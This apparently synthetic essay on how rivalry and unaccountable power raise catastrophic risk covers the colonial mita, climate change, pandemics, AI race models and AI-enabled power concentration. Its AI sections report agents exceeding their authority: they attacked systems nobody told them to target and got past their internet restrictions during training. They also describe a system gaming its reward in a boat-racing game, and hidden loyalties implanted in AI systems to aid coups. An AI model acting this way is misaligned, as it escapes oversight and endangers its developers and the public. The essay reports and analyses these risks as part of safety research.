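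Dell's findings support the argument about unchecked power better than the argument about inequality. In her account, large landowners shielded peasants from a state that took even more, although they did not aim to make peasants prosperous. She therefore doubts that unequal landholding is the best explanation for Latin America's poor long-run growth. The theory that blames it compares haciendas with secure small farms like those in North America, but Peru's government would not have protected such farms.

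The damage was not permanent either. Agüero and Campanario found that new cash payments to poor families and pensioners reduced the income gap from 34.4 to 28.7 per cent, and that the gap in poverty rates among the poorest households disappeared. The government had designed these payments for poor people nationwide, not to repair the effects of the mita. Agüero and Campanario also found no significant income gap between the two sides among households whose heads were born in the 1990s. The spending gap, however, remained around 30 per cent through 2019, although people on both sides became richer.

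Leticia Arroyo Abad and Noel Maurer (2022) reached a different result from Dell's. They compared colonial settlements with and without forced labour and found no difference in literacy in either 1876 or 2007. Both studies could be right, because literacy is a different outcome from consumption, and Dell herself found only weak evidence of an effect on schooling today.

### Climate change

A few large producers extract most of the world's fossil fuels. FJehn attributes the vast majority of carbon dioxide emissions to around 100 producers and notes that six countries hold 80 per cent of fossil fuel reserves. Carbon Majors, a database run by the think tank InfluenceMap, linked half of the emissions from fossil fuels and cement in 2023 to 36 companies. Governments owned 16 of the top 20.

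These figures mostly count the carbon that customers release when they burn what the companies sell. If a driver burns petrol from Saudi Aramco, the emissions required both the company and the driver, so attributing all of them to Aramco does not clear the driver of responsibility.

Emissions are also unequal among consumers. Oxfam and the Stockholm Environment Institute estimated that the richest 1 per cent of people caused 16 per cent of consumption emissions in 2019, the richest tenth about half, and the poorest half only about 8 per cent. The richest tenth included many ordinary workers in rich countries, because an income of roughly $40,000 a year was enough to qualify. Emissions linked to privately owned capital are more concentrated, and the *World Inequality Report 2026* attributes 77 per cent of them to the richest tenth. Large shareholders also have more influence than consumers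 over what a company does next, even when both are responsible for similar amounts of carbon.

The clearest evidence that power affected the response to climate change comes from Exxon. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, 2023) compared forecasts that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average they projected warming of 0.20°C per decade, and they were at least as good as forecasts by independent scientists. Yet in 1999 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, said climate projections rested on unproven models or speculation.

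Supran and Oreskes found a similar contrast in 2017. About 80 per cent of ExxonMobil's internal documents that took a position accepted that human activity was warming the planet, while 81 per cent of its newspaper advertorials expressed doubt. The company denies that it misled the public.

The company's knowledge was largely public, however. Its scientists published many of their findings in journals, and in 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences had predicted substantial warming. Governments could have acted without seeing the company's internal documents. The advertorials may have made it easier for voters and politicians to ignore scientists, but nobody has a good estimate of how many years of delay they caused.

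The main rival explanation is that cutting emissions is a collective action problem. Liu and colleagues give climate change as an example of a failure to coordinate against a known risk. Equal power would not remove this problem. Suppose there are 100 equally powerful countries, and each can cut its emissions at a cost of 10. Each country's cut prevents damage worth 0.2 in each of the 100 countries.

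| What the other 99 countries do | Net gain for a country that cuts | Net gain for a country that does not |
|---|---|---|
| All cut emissions | 10 | 19.8 |
| None cuts emissions | −9.8 | 0 |

Every country would be better off if all cut emissions than if none did, but each gains 9.8 by not cutting its own, whatever the others do.

Cheap fuel is also popular. France's government cancelled a rise in fuel tax in 2018 after the "yellow vest" protests. Kazakhstan's authoritarian government restored price caps on fuel in 2022 after protests turned violent. Democracies, including the United States and most of Europe, produced a large share of the carbon already in the atmosphere.

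Votes in Washington State provide a rough test of how much industry influence matters. In 2016 voters rejected a carbon tax by 59 to 41 per cent. In 2018 they rejected a different carbon fee by about 57 to 43, after opponents, mostly oil companies, raised more than $31 million. Opponents had far less money in 2016, so voters evidently did not need an expensive campaign to turn down a carbon tax. But the two proposals differed, and the 2018 vote might have been closer without the oil companies' money. Voters' resistance to climate policy is also not fixed, since in 2024 they decided by a wide margin to keep a state law that caps emissions and makes polluters pay for permits.

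Governments also solved a similar problem without much change in who held power. In 1987 they agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A few large companies made most of these chemicals, and the biggest, DuPont, had opposed regulation. But substitutes were feasible, and giving up the chemicals cost far less than giving up coal and oil would have. So the same distribution of power can apparently lead to different results when the costs differ.

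Fossil fuel producers probably delayed action on climate change, and some knew the danger when they did. But most of the emissions are hard to explain without the billions of people who wanted heat, transport and electricity.

### Inequality and pandemic deaths

The Global Council on Inequality, AIDS and Pandemics, which UNAIDS convened, argued in *Breaking the Inequality-Pandemic Cycle* (2025) that inequality makes pandemics more likely, deadlier and longer, and that pandemics then increase inequality. The council reported that COVID-19 pushed 165 million people into poverty while the world's richest people increased their wealth by more than a quarter. It also found that more unequal countries had higher death rates from COVID-19 and AIDS.

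This link is plausible because people in crowded housing cannot easily isolate, and those without sick pay may go to work while infectious. Vaccines also reached rich countries first. At the end of 2021, when many Europeans and Americans were receiving a third dose, fewer than one in ten Africans had completed a first course. FJehn cites interviews in which a health security expert said that if Britain or the United States makes something, its first obligation is to its own citizens. Accountable governments may therefore protect their voters at the expense of foreigners, as they sometimes do in war.

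The effect of inequality is difficult to separate from that of poverty. Suppose a person's risk of dying in a pandemic is 0.8 per cent divided by their income. In a country where everyone has an income of 2, the death rate is 0.4 per cent. In another country with the same average income, half the people have an income of 1 and half have 3. The poor die at a rate of 0.8 per cent and the rich at about 0.27 per cent, so the overall rate is about 0.53 per cent. The unequal country has a third more deaths even though each person's risk depends only on their own income.

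Redistributing income would save lives in that example, so inequality is a cause in a practical sense. The example involves no corruption, elite influence or loss of trust, though, the mechanisms that would connect the deaths to concentrated power. Telling these explanations apart requires data on individuals, but most international comparisons use national averages.

Age and poor records also distort the comparison. COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people, so a young, unequal country could have fewer deaths than an old, equal one. Countries with weak governments often fail to record deaths, which can hide a link with inequality. Latin America is very unequal and was badly affected, but it also had many informal workers and overstretched hospitals. Slovakia, one of the most equal countries in Europe by income, lost a larger share of its people than Britain did.

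Research that adjusts for age suggests that other features of a society matter too. A 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries found lower infection rates where there was less corruption and people had more trust in the government and one another. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2023) found that adjusted death rates in the United States ranged from 147 per 100,000 people in Hawaii to 581 in Arizona. States with less poverty, more education and more trust tended to do better. Trust is hard to interpret because people may trust a government for its competence, which would also save more lives.

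AIDS in South Africa gives more direct evidence about power. President Thabo Mbeki questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and his government delayed the use of antiretroviral drugs. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues (2008) estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005. South Africa had a free press and free elections, but Mbeki's party still won about 70 per cent of the vote in 2004. The Constitutional Court did more to restrain him. In 2002, after campaigners sued, it ordered the government to provide a drug that helps prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies.

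### Why people do not stop a worsening harm

*Disempowerment spirals*, an essay on existential risk, explains why people may never stop a harm, even as it keeps getting worse. In a disempowerment spiral, a threat weakens the capacity to respond to it, which lets the threat grow and weaken that capacity further. When organised crime takes over a city, for instance, criminals intimidate witnesses and bribe police officers, and each success makes the next one easier.

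The essay distinguishes three capacities that a threat can weaken. Reasoning is the capacity to notice a problem and work out what to do. Spies can damage this capacity by tampering with an intelligence service's information. Implementation is the capacity to act, which a country loses if an enemy destroys its factories. Coordination is the capacity to act together, which political polarisation can weaken even when most people recognise the danger.

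A small model shows why acting late can be too late. Suppose a threat grows by a fifth each year and a society can remove 20 units of it a year. The society can control any threat smaller than 100 units, because a fifth of 100 is 20. Now suppose that each unit of the threat also reduces the society's capacity by 0.2 units. If T is the size of the threat, its yearly change is

0.2T − (20 − 0.2T) = 0.4T − 20.

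The threat now shrinks when it is below 50 units and grows when above, so the point of no return comes at half the size. At that point the society still has half its original capacity, and its members might reasonably believe they have time left.

*Disempowerment spirals* acknowledges that it has no tight argument that most existential risks work this way. It also considers the objection that humanity may never have had enough foresight or coordination to control the largest threats. Climate change fits that objection better than it fits the spiral. Warming has damaged some poor countries' ability to protect themselves, but the largest emitters have become richer and have much cheaper solar power than they had in 1990. From the beginning, they lacked an effective agreement to cut emissions.

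The profits from a harm can weaken the response to it, even when the harm itself does not. An oil company can spend its earnings on advertisements that cast doubt on climate science, and the resulting delay brings it more earnings. Critics of concentrated power have this kind of spiral in mind. If it is occurring, the response should improve when the industry loses money or influence.

People can also reverse a spiral with outside help. HIV destroys the immune system that would normally fight it, and the epidemic in southern Africa killed many of the nurses and teachers the region needed to respond. But drug prices fell, foreign governments paid for treatment, and campaigners kept pressing their own governments. By 2024, AIDS was killing about 630,000 people a year worldwide, down from around 2 million at the peak in the 2000s.

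### What equal power would have prevented

The mita could not have existed if the conscripts had been able to refuse. Spain could still have mined silver with free workers, but it would have had to pay them more and probably have produced less. Marshall Islanders would presumably have refused the nuclear tests if they had been able to, although the United States might then have held them elsewhere.

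Epidemics are different, because equal power does not stop a new virus from infecting people. Smallpox would probably have killed huge numbers of people in the Andes even if the Spanish had come only to trade. HIV would still have spread from people who did not know they had it, but many fewer people would have died after 1996 if access to treatment had been equal.

Climate change would probably have happened too. The richest tenth of people and the poorest half each have a share of the world's income close to their share of consumption emissions. If emissions stayed proportional to income, sharing the same income equally would leave total emissions almost unchanged. But if power had also been equal, Bangladesh and the Pacific islands would have had as much influence as the largest emitters and would have pressed for earlier cuts, which coal companies would have found harder to block.

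Even then, many of the people warming will hurt most have not been born yet. They cannot vote, however power is distributed among the living, so their protection depends on how much present voters and governments care about them.

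## How rivalry and unaccountable control raise AI risk

Writers on AI risk often divide it into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories concentrate on the last step before the harm. They added a structural perspective, which looks at the incentives that led people to build or use the system as they did. They compared this to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche, rather than what triggered it.

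On this view, even an accident or a loss of control over AI can have political causes. Developers and governments that fear losing to a rival accept risks they would otherwise refuse, and the people exposed to those risks have no say in the decision.

### Accidents and the pressures behind them

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is a fatal crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned that brake off, and the victim had no part in that decision. The engineers feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

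The crash is only partly a structural case. In the structural perspective, the risk would often be much the same if one person had acted differently, but this victim would probably have lived if the engineers had left the brake enabled. The pressures better explain why some company was likely to make such a choice eventually, and showing that would take evidence from many companies.

The word "structural" can also make it too easy to excuse those responsible, including companies that cut corners under pressure. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah said that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggested to him that nobody in particular was at fault.

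Legislatures and courts can change companies' incentives, but no authority above states can do the same for governments. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, knew that autonomous weapons could fail, but thought the United States might adopt them anyway if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might similarly tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

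AI can also make rivalry between states more dangerous even when no system fails. If AI improved data analysis enough for one country to find another's missile submarines, the second might escalate early in a crisis for fear of losing its ability to retaliate. In Fearon's bargaining model, this kind of advantage to striking first makes peace harder to keep.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much risk developers would take in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

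A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, teams do not care who wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.1, and that the enmity is 0.5. The leader can win with a safety level of 0.8, which gives it a score of 0.7. The other team could beat that only by reducing its own safety below 0.4, so its chance of success would be less than 0.4. If it lets the leader win, it has a 0.8 chance of an outcome worth 0.5, an expected value of 0.4. It therefore gains nothing by reducing safety further, and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent.

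If the enmity rises to 1, the weaker team gets nothing from the leader's success and would give up nearly all its precautions for a chance of winning. To stay ahead, the leader has to reduce its safety level to 0.4, which raises the chance of disaster to 60 per cent. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The danger is therefore greatest between closely matched rivals with high enmity.

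Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ set to 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 23% | 42% | 67% |

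Teams that know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities take more risks. If two bitter rivals know nothing about these capabilities, a team that reduces its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. But it also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel, so the team has no reason to give up any precautions. A team has a much stronger reason to give them up if it knows that a rival is just behind or that it is weak itself.

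The results depend heavily on μ. When μ is small, capability matters less and a team gains more by cutting corners. With μ at 1, two bitter rivals face at least a 50 per cent chance of disaster, whatever they know.

More teams usually mean more danger in this model, so it supports blaming rivalry but fits poorly with the idea that concentrated power is the root of the problem. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could merge, although a merged team would also hold more power.

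### When rivals might restrain themselves

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

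When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a leading firm pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. Firms are also more likely to hold back when safety progresses faster or when they are more patient. Self-interest can therefore be enough to slow a race, provided the firms recognise the danger and expect a disaster to harm them too.

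Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict the earlier result on information because the two models concern different uses of it. Knowing that a rival is close behind can make a firm hurry, but an agreement is easier to keep when each firm can quickly see whether the other has broken it. An inspector who verified firms' speed without revealing who was ahead might help them keep an agreement without giving them that reason to hurry.

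There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate reward, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version of the game.

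The results supported neither of the preregistered hypotheses. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was only just significant in one model (P = 0.048) and not significant in another (P = 0.113), so the evidence for it is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

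The players endangered only themselves, whereas an AI developer also endangers its rivals and the public. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people copy a rival's risk-taking, but it cannot show whether they would do so when their choices could harm strangers.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

The clearest case of a developer changing its policy because of competition is that of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its original safety policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

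Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also promised to follow some of the stricter industry recommendations if it could be confident that its competitors were doing the same. The July revision of the policy still has an appendix of such conditional commitments.

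This is close to what the race model predicts, but Anthropic changed its policy because it expected such pressure, and it acknowledged that the situation it described had "not yet arisen". A company that simply wanted to keep developing its products could give the same explanation, so the stated reason is only moderate evidence of the real one.

At about that time, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Within months, OpenAI and Anthropic had each done so, at least briefly. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had told them to target, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run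 on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

After an agent got past its internet restrictions during training on 20 September, OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, as well as tests and uses that gave them access to tools. The Associated Press reported in September that training would resume only when the company was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model it planned to release in October.

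These pauses count against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. One possible explanation comes from Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a firm with a lead can wait when the danger is high. Alberto judged in a newsletter article, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier. But the companies also paused after their own systems failed, when continuing might have lost them customers or led to lawsuits. Stopping for a few weeks after an accident is much easier than going slowly for years while a rival catches up.

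Many people in the industry wanted a longer slowdown. In July, AI employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

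His plan would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. He argued that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). But he insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and supported limits on chip exports to prevent this. The plan would therefore reduce rivalry between American companies sooner than rivalry between states.

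Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed the idea, but then said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would do little about dangers that arise during training, such as the September incident at OpenAI.

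Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two governments still agreed to talk. Axios reports that on 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but both sides would still have reason to hurry.

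Four days later, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them.

### Why one company's restraint achieves little

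In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimated how much a common limit could add to voluntary restraint. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main example, three racing companies take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that best serves their joint interests, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is about 4 per cent.

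If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, so the risk falls much less than under a common rule. Audits like those in the Accord can reduce the risk at a given speed, but they would not reduce what each company gains from going faster.

The numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and chose the strength of competition so that the model reproduced the assumed racing speed. The model is more useful for comparing policies than for estimating the danger.

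### Who bears the risk

Ending the race would not by itself make developers accountable. Suppose that rushing a system out earns a company 5 but adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe in which the company would lose 100 and the world 1,000,000. The company gains from rushing because its expected loss is only 1, while the world's is 10,000. A company with no competitors would have the same reason to rush. Its position is similar to that of the leader in Jackson and Morelli's model who keeps the spoils of war while others bear the losses.

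Gan's common rule has this weakness too. It counts only the companies' own losses, so companies that coordinated perfectly could still accept more risk than the public would. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a related objection to Amodei's plan. He agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

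Government rules could give the public more say, but they might not. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government intervention might mainly protect the leading firms and their profits. Checks on developers would have to come from people who neither profit from the systems nor depend on the companies that do.

### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

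For each risk in their area of knowledge, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it could cause over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this first assuming that nobody would add new safeguards, then assuming that companies and governments would take practical, cost-effective measures.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | Chance with practical safeguards |
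|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

On the five-point severity scale, competitive dynamics scored 3.49, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest score, and power centralisation scored 3.47. The order of the risks means little because the uncertainty is large. The 95 per cent intervals are 12.0 to 21.6 per cent for competitive dynamics and 12.1 to 24.8 per cent for power centralisation.

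The experts thought safeguards would help more against competition than against the centralisation of power. One wrote that centralisation was "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations building AI are also best placed to capture its benefits. Saeri and colleagues caution that larger falls in estimated risk may partly reflect higher starting estimates, and that experts may have imagined different safeguards.

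The definition of catastrophe was also broad, covering more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or an authoritarian government that could not be removed. Because such a government counted as a catastrophe, it is unclear how much the experts expected concentrated power to cause other disasters and how much they considered it a disaster in itself.

The risks also overlap, since a race could lead a company to release a misaligned system, and that one event could count under both headings. The experts specialised in AI risk but were not proven forecasters. Some had nominated themselves, and 79 per cent came from Europe or North America. Participants in forecasting tournaments have given much lower probabilities of catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, though under far stricter definitions. The study is good evidence that specialists take rivalry and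 concentrated power seriously, but it gives little indication of how likely either is to cause a catastrophe.

The experts judged users and the public most vulnerable, and gave developers and governments most of the responsibility. Airline passengers also rely on engineers and regulators, but Saeri and colleagues argue that aviation differs because it has standards and liability laws that press engineers to be careful, which are still new or missing for AI.

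### The technical objection

Rivalry does not explain why a powerful AI system would be dangerous in the first place. Many researchers worry most about misalignment, in which a system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intend. Developers train modern systems instead of writing out every rule, and they often reward something that only approximates what they want. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) describes a system that was trained to play a boat-racing game but went in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

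A single developer that answered to the public and had no deadline would still have to solve this problem, and might fail. CAIS also gives three examples of disasters that happened when competitive pressure was low: the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, and an anthrax leak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk.

Two of these examples support the objection less than they appear to. The anthrax leaked from a secret biological weapons plant that the Soviet Union ran because of its rivalry with the West. At Chernobyl, Soviet secrecy had kept operators from learning about dangerous flaws in the reactor. Three Mile Island is a better example. A public regulator oversaw the plant and the United States had a free press, yet a stuck valve and confused operators still caused a partial meltdown.

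The race model cannot test the objection, because in it a team that takes every precaution never causes a disaster. To allow for technical failure, suppose that full precautions work only with probability q and that weaker ones are proportionally less effective. This reduces the value of every success by the same factor, so the teams make the same choices as before. The table compares a single unhurried developer with two bitter rivals who know each other's capabilities.

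| Chance that full precautions work (q) | Disaster with one unhurried developer | Disaster with two rivals | Added by the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 45% | 40 points |
| 70% | 30% | 59% | 29 points |
| 20% | 80% | 88% | 8 points |

In this version, rivalry adds the most danger when developers nearly know how to build a safe system. If they have little idea how, most of the danger would remain even without a race.

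Defenders of the political explanation can reply that a developer could decide not to build a system if it knows its precautions will probably fail. If it goes ahead anyway, it may do so out of fear of a rival or indifference to the people it endangers. Amodei argues similarly in his November essay that people can change the risk. It depends, for example, on how carefully developers train a system and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

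Public accountability can help prevent AI disasters when the danger is visible, but it offers little protection against a fault that neither the developer nor the public can see. A system could pass every test and fail later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

### The source of the danger and the time to deal with it

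Rivalry is sometimes the source of the danger. A government that builds autonomous weapons only because its enemy might have them creates a hazard that would not otherwise exist. Likewise, the engineers who turned off Uber's emergency brake disabled a safeguard that would have worked. In such cases, ending the competition would remove much of the risk.

Rivalry raises the risk from misalignment mainly by reducing the time available to find a solution. Slowing down therefore helps only if researchers learn enough in the extra time. In Gan's main example, a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would otherwise have been. If researchers learned a tenth as much in a year, the figure would be about 90 per cent. Existing systems would still pose a risk during a delay, so a delay in which nobody learned anything could make a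 catastrophe more likely.

Amodei's case for an extra year or two therefore depends on how fast safety research can progress. Gan's rate doesn't help estimate this, because Gan chose it to fit the AI Futures Project's scenario. OpenAI's pauses provide a little evidence. In September, one of its agents got past its restrictions only weeks after the company had paused training and strengthened its controls. That could mean the technical problem needs years of work, or that OpenAI resumed too soon because it feared falling behind.

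## How AI could concentrate power

Rivalry and unaccountable control can make AI more dangerous, and AI could in turn make power less accountable. Mao needed officials to take grain from hungry villages, and Roman emperors needed soldiers, who sometimes supported a rival. A ruler with capable AI might need far fewer people to carry out orders, and so would have fewer people who could disobey or overthrow them.

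Stead and Hobbs use the term "extreme AI-driven power concentration" for situations that meet three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire great power. That actor or group must use the power to severely disempower a majority of people. The arrangement must then become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Many worrying situations do not meet all of these conditions. A company that makes enormous profits from AI but pays its taxes and obeys the courts meets only the first. A junta that uses AI to watch its citizens but falls after five years does not meet the third. North Korea's rulers have held nearly total power over their people for more than seventy years, but they gained it without AI, and they rule only a tiny share of humanity.

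An actor could gain a lead in AI gradually, or quickly if its systems began to improve themselves. It could also steal or commandeer systems that others had built, or control the chips and data centres that everyone needs. Public access to AI is not a complete safeguard, because a developer could let everyone use its systems and still keep almost all the profit.

### Why rulers have needed other people

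Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people influence governments and markets explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because states and companies need their work. A government that depends on taxpayers and skilled workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, even if it doesn't care about them. This implicit influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

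Even a totalitarian state needs people in its army and police, and they can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Suppose an illegal seizure of power requires the help of 20 commanders, and each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of the commanders, the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

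Military commanders watch one another, and many will join whichever side seems to be winning, so their decisions aren't independent. Copies of an AI system would act even more alike. If a president gave an unlawful order, every copy might refuse it or every copy might obey it, depending on how the developer had trained the system. One decision about training could replace thousands of separate decisions by soldiers and officials.

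If AI replaces the people who carry out orders, the loss of their ability to refuse matters only to the extent that they would have used it. Chinese officials kept collecting grain during the famine of 1959–61, and American crews bombed Tokyo when ordered to. The need for people's cooperation has been an unreliable check on atrocities, although it has probably done more to prevent coups, where soldiers who choose the losing side risk execution.

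### Seizing a state

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar applied this reasoning to coups in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They were concerned that leaders might build military AI that obeyed them personally, that developers might give systems hidden loyalties, and that a few people might have access to far better AI than anyone else. Hadshar added in her 80,000 Hours profile that an attacker with a large advantage in hacking might take over or disable many military systems at once.

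An AI system with a hidden loyalty would behave as its buyers expected while secretly serving someone else. If it helped to develop later systems, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and an army might eventually buy one of them. Outsiders might not be able to detect the loyalty if the company that built the system had the best tools for examining it.

Mature democracies almost never have coups today. But small forces have sometimes taken power elsewhere by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. An attacker with AI forces might similarly need only enough of them to make resistance look hopeless.

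A coup of this kind would still take many steps. Generals have strong reasons not to buy weapons that could turn on them, and they would presumably test the systems first, although fear of a rival could make them hurry. Nobody has attempted such a coup, so there are no past cases for estimating how often one would succeed. A group that seized one government would still face other states, some with nuclear weapons. No single institution today makes all the important decisions about the world's future, so Hadshar treats a successful coup as a possible step towards extreme concentration of power.

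Developers could make a coup harder by training AI systems to follow the law and letting outside auditors check them for hidden loyalties. Legislatures could require the military to share its best AI systems with them. Close government supervision of AI companies would make it harder for a company to seize power, but it could make it easier for officials to do so.

### Wages, capital and the intelligence curse

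AI could concentrate wealth without anyone breaking the law. For more than a century, about 60 per cent of national output in the United States has gone to pay for labour. If AI does the same work more cheaply, more of that money will go to the owners of companies, machines and land, and ownership is much more unequal than pay.

Suppose the richest tenth of people receive 25 per cent of all wages and 60 per cent of all income from capital. If wages make up 60 per cent of total income, this group receives 39 per cent of the total. If wages fall to 20 per cent of total income and nothing else changes, the group's share rises to 53 per cent.

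Earlier machines also replaced workers, but they created new jobs that people did better than machines. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because it might learn the new jobs too. Bales (2025) notes in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that higher productivity could instead increase demand for the tasks that remain. Even then, wages might fall or unemployment might rise while people learned new skills.

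The economist Carvalho (2025) explores a political version of this danger in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. Governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals might exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies could then buy much of the energy and transport industries, and security concerns would draw them into partnership with the state. The companies could punish a country by withholding systems it could not do without, which Carvalho compares to calling a national strike.

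This part of Carvalho's argument depends on advanced AI continuing to require a great deal of money and secret knowledge. If competitors could catch up cheaply, no company could extort a country for long. But he believes another danger would remain, because elites of every kind would stop depending on ordinary workers. They would then have less reason to support public education or to pay for a basic income for people who had lost their jobs.

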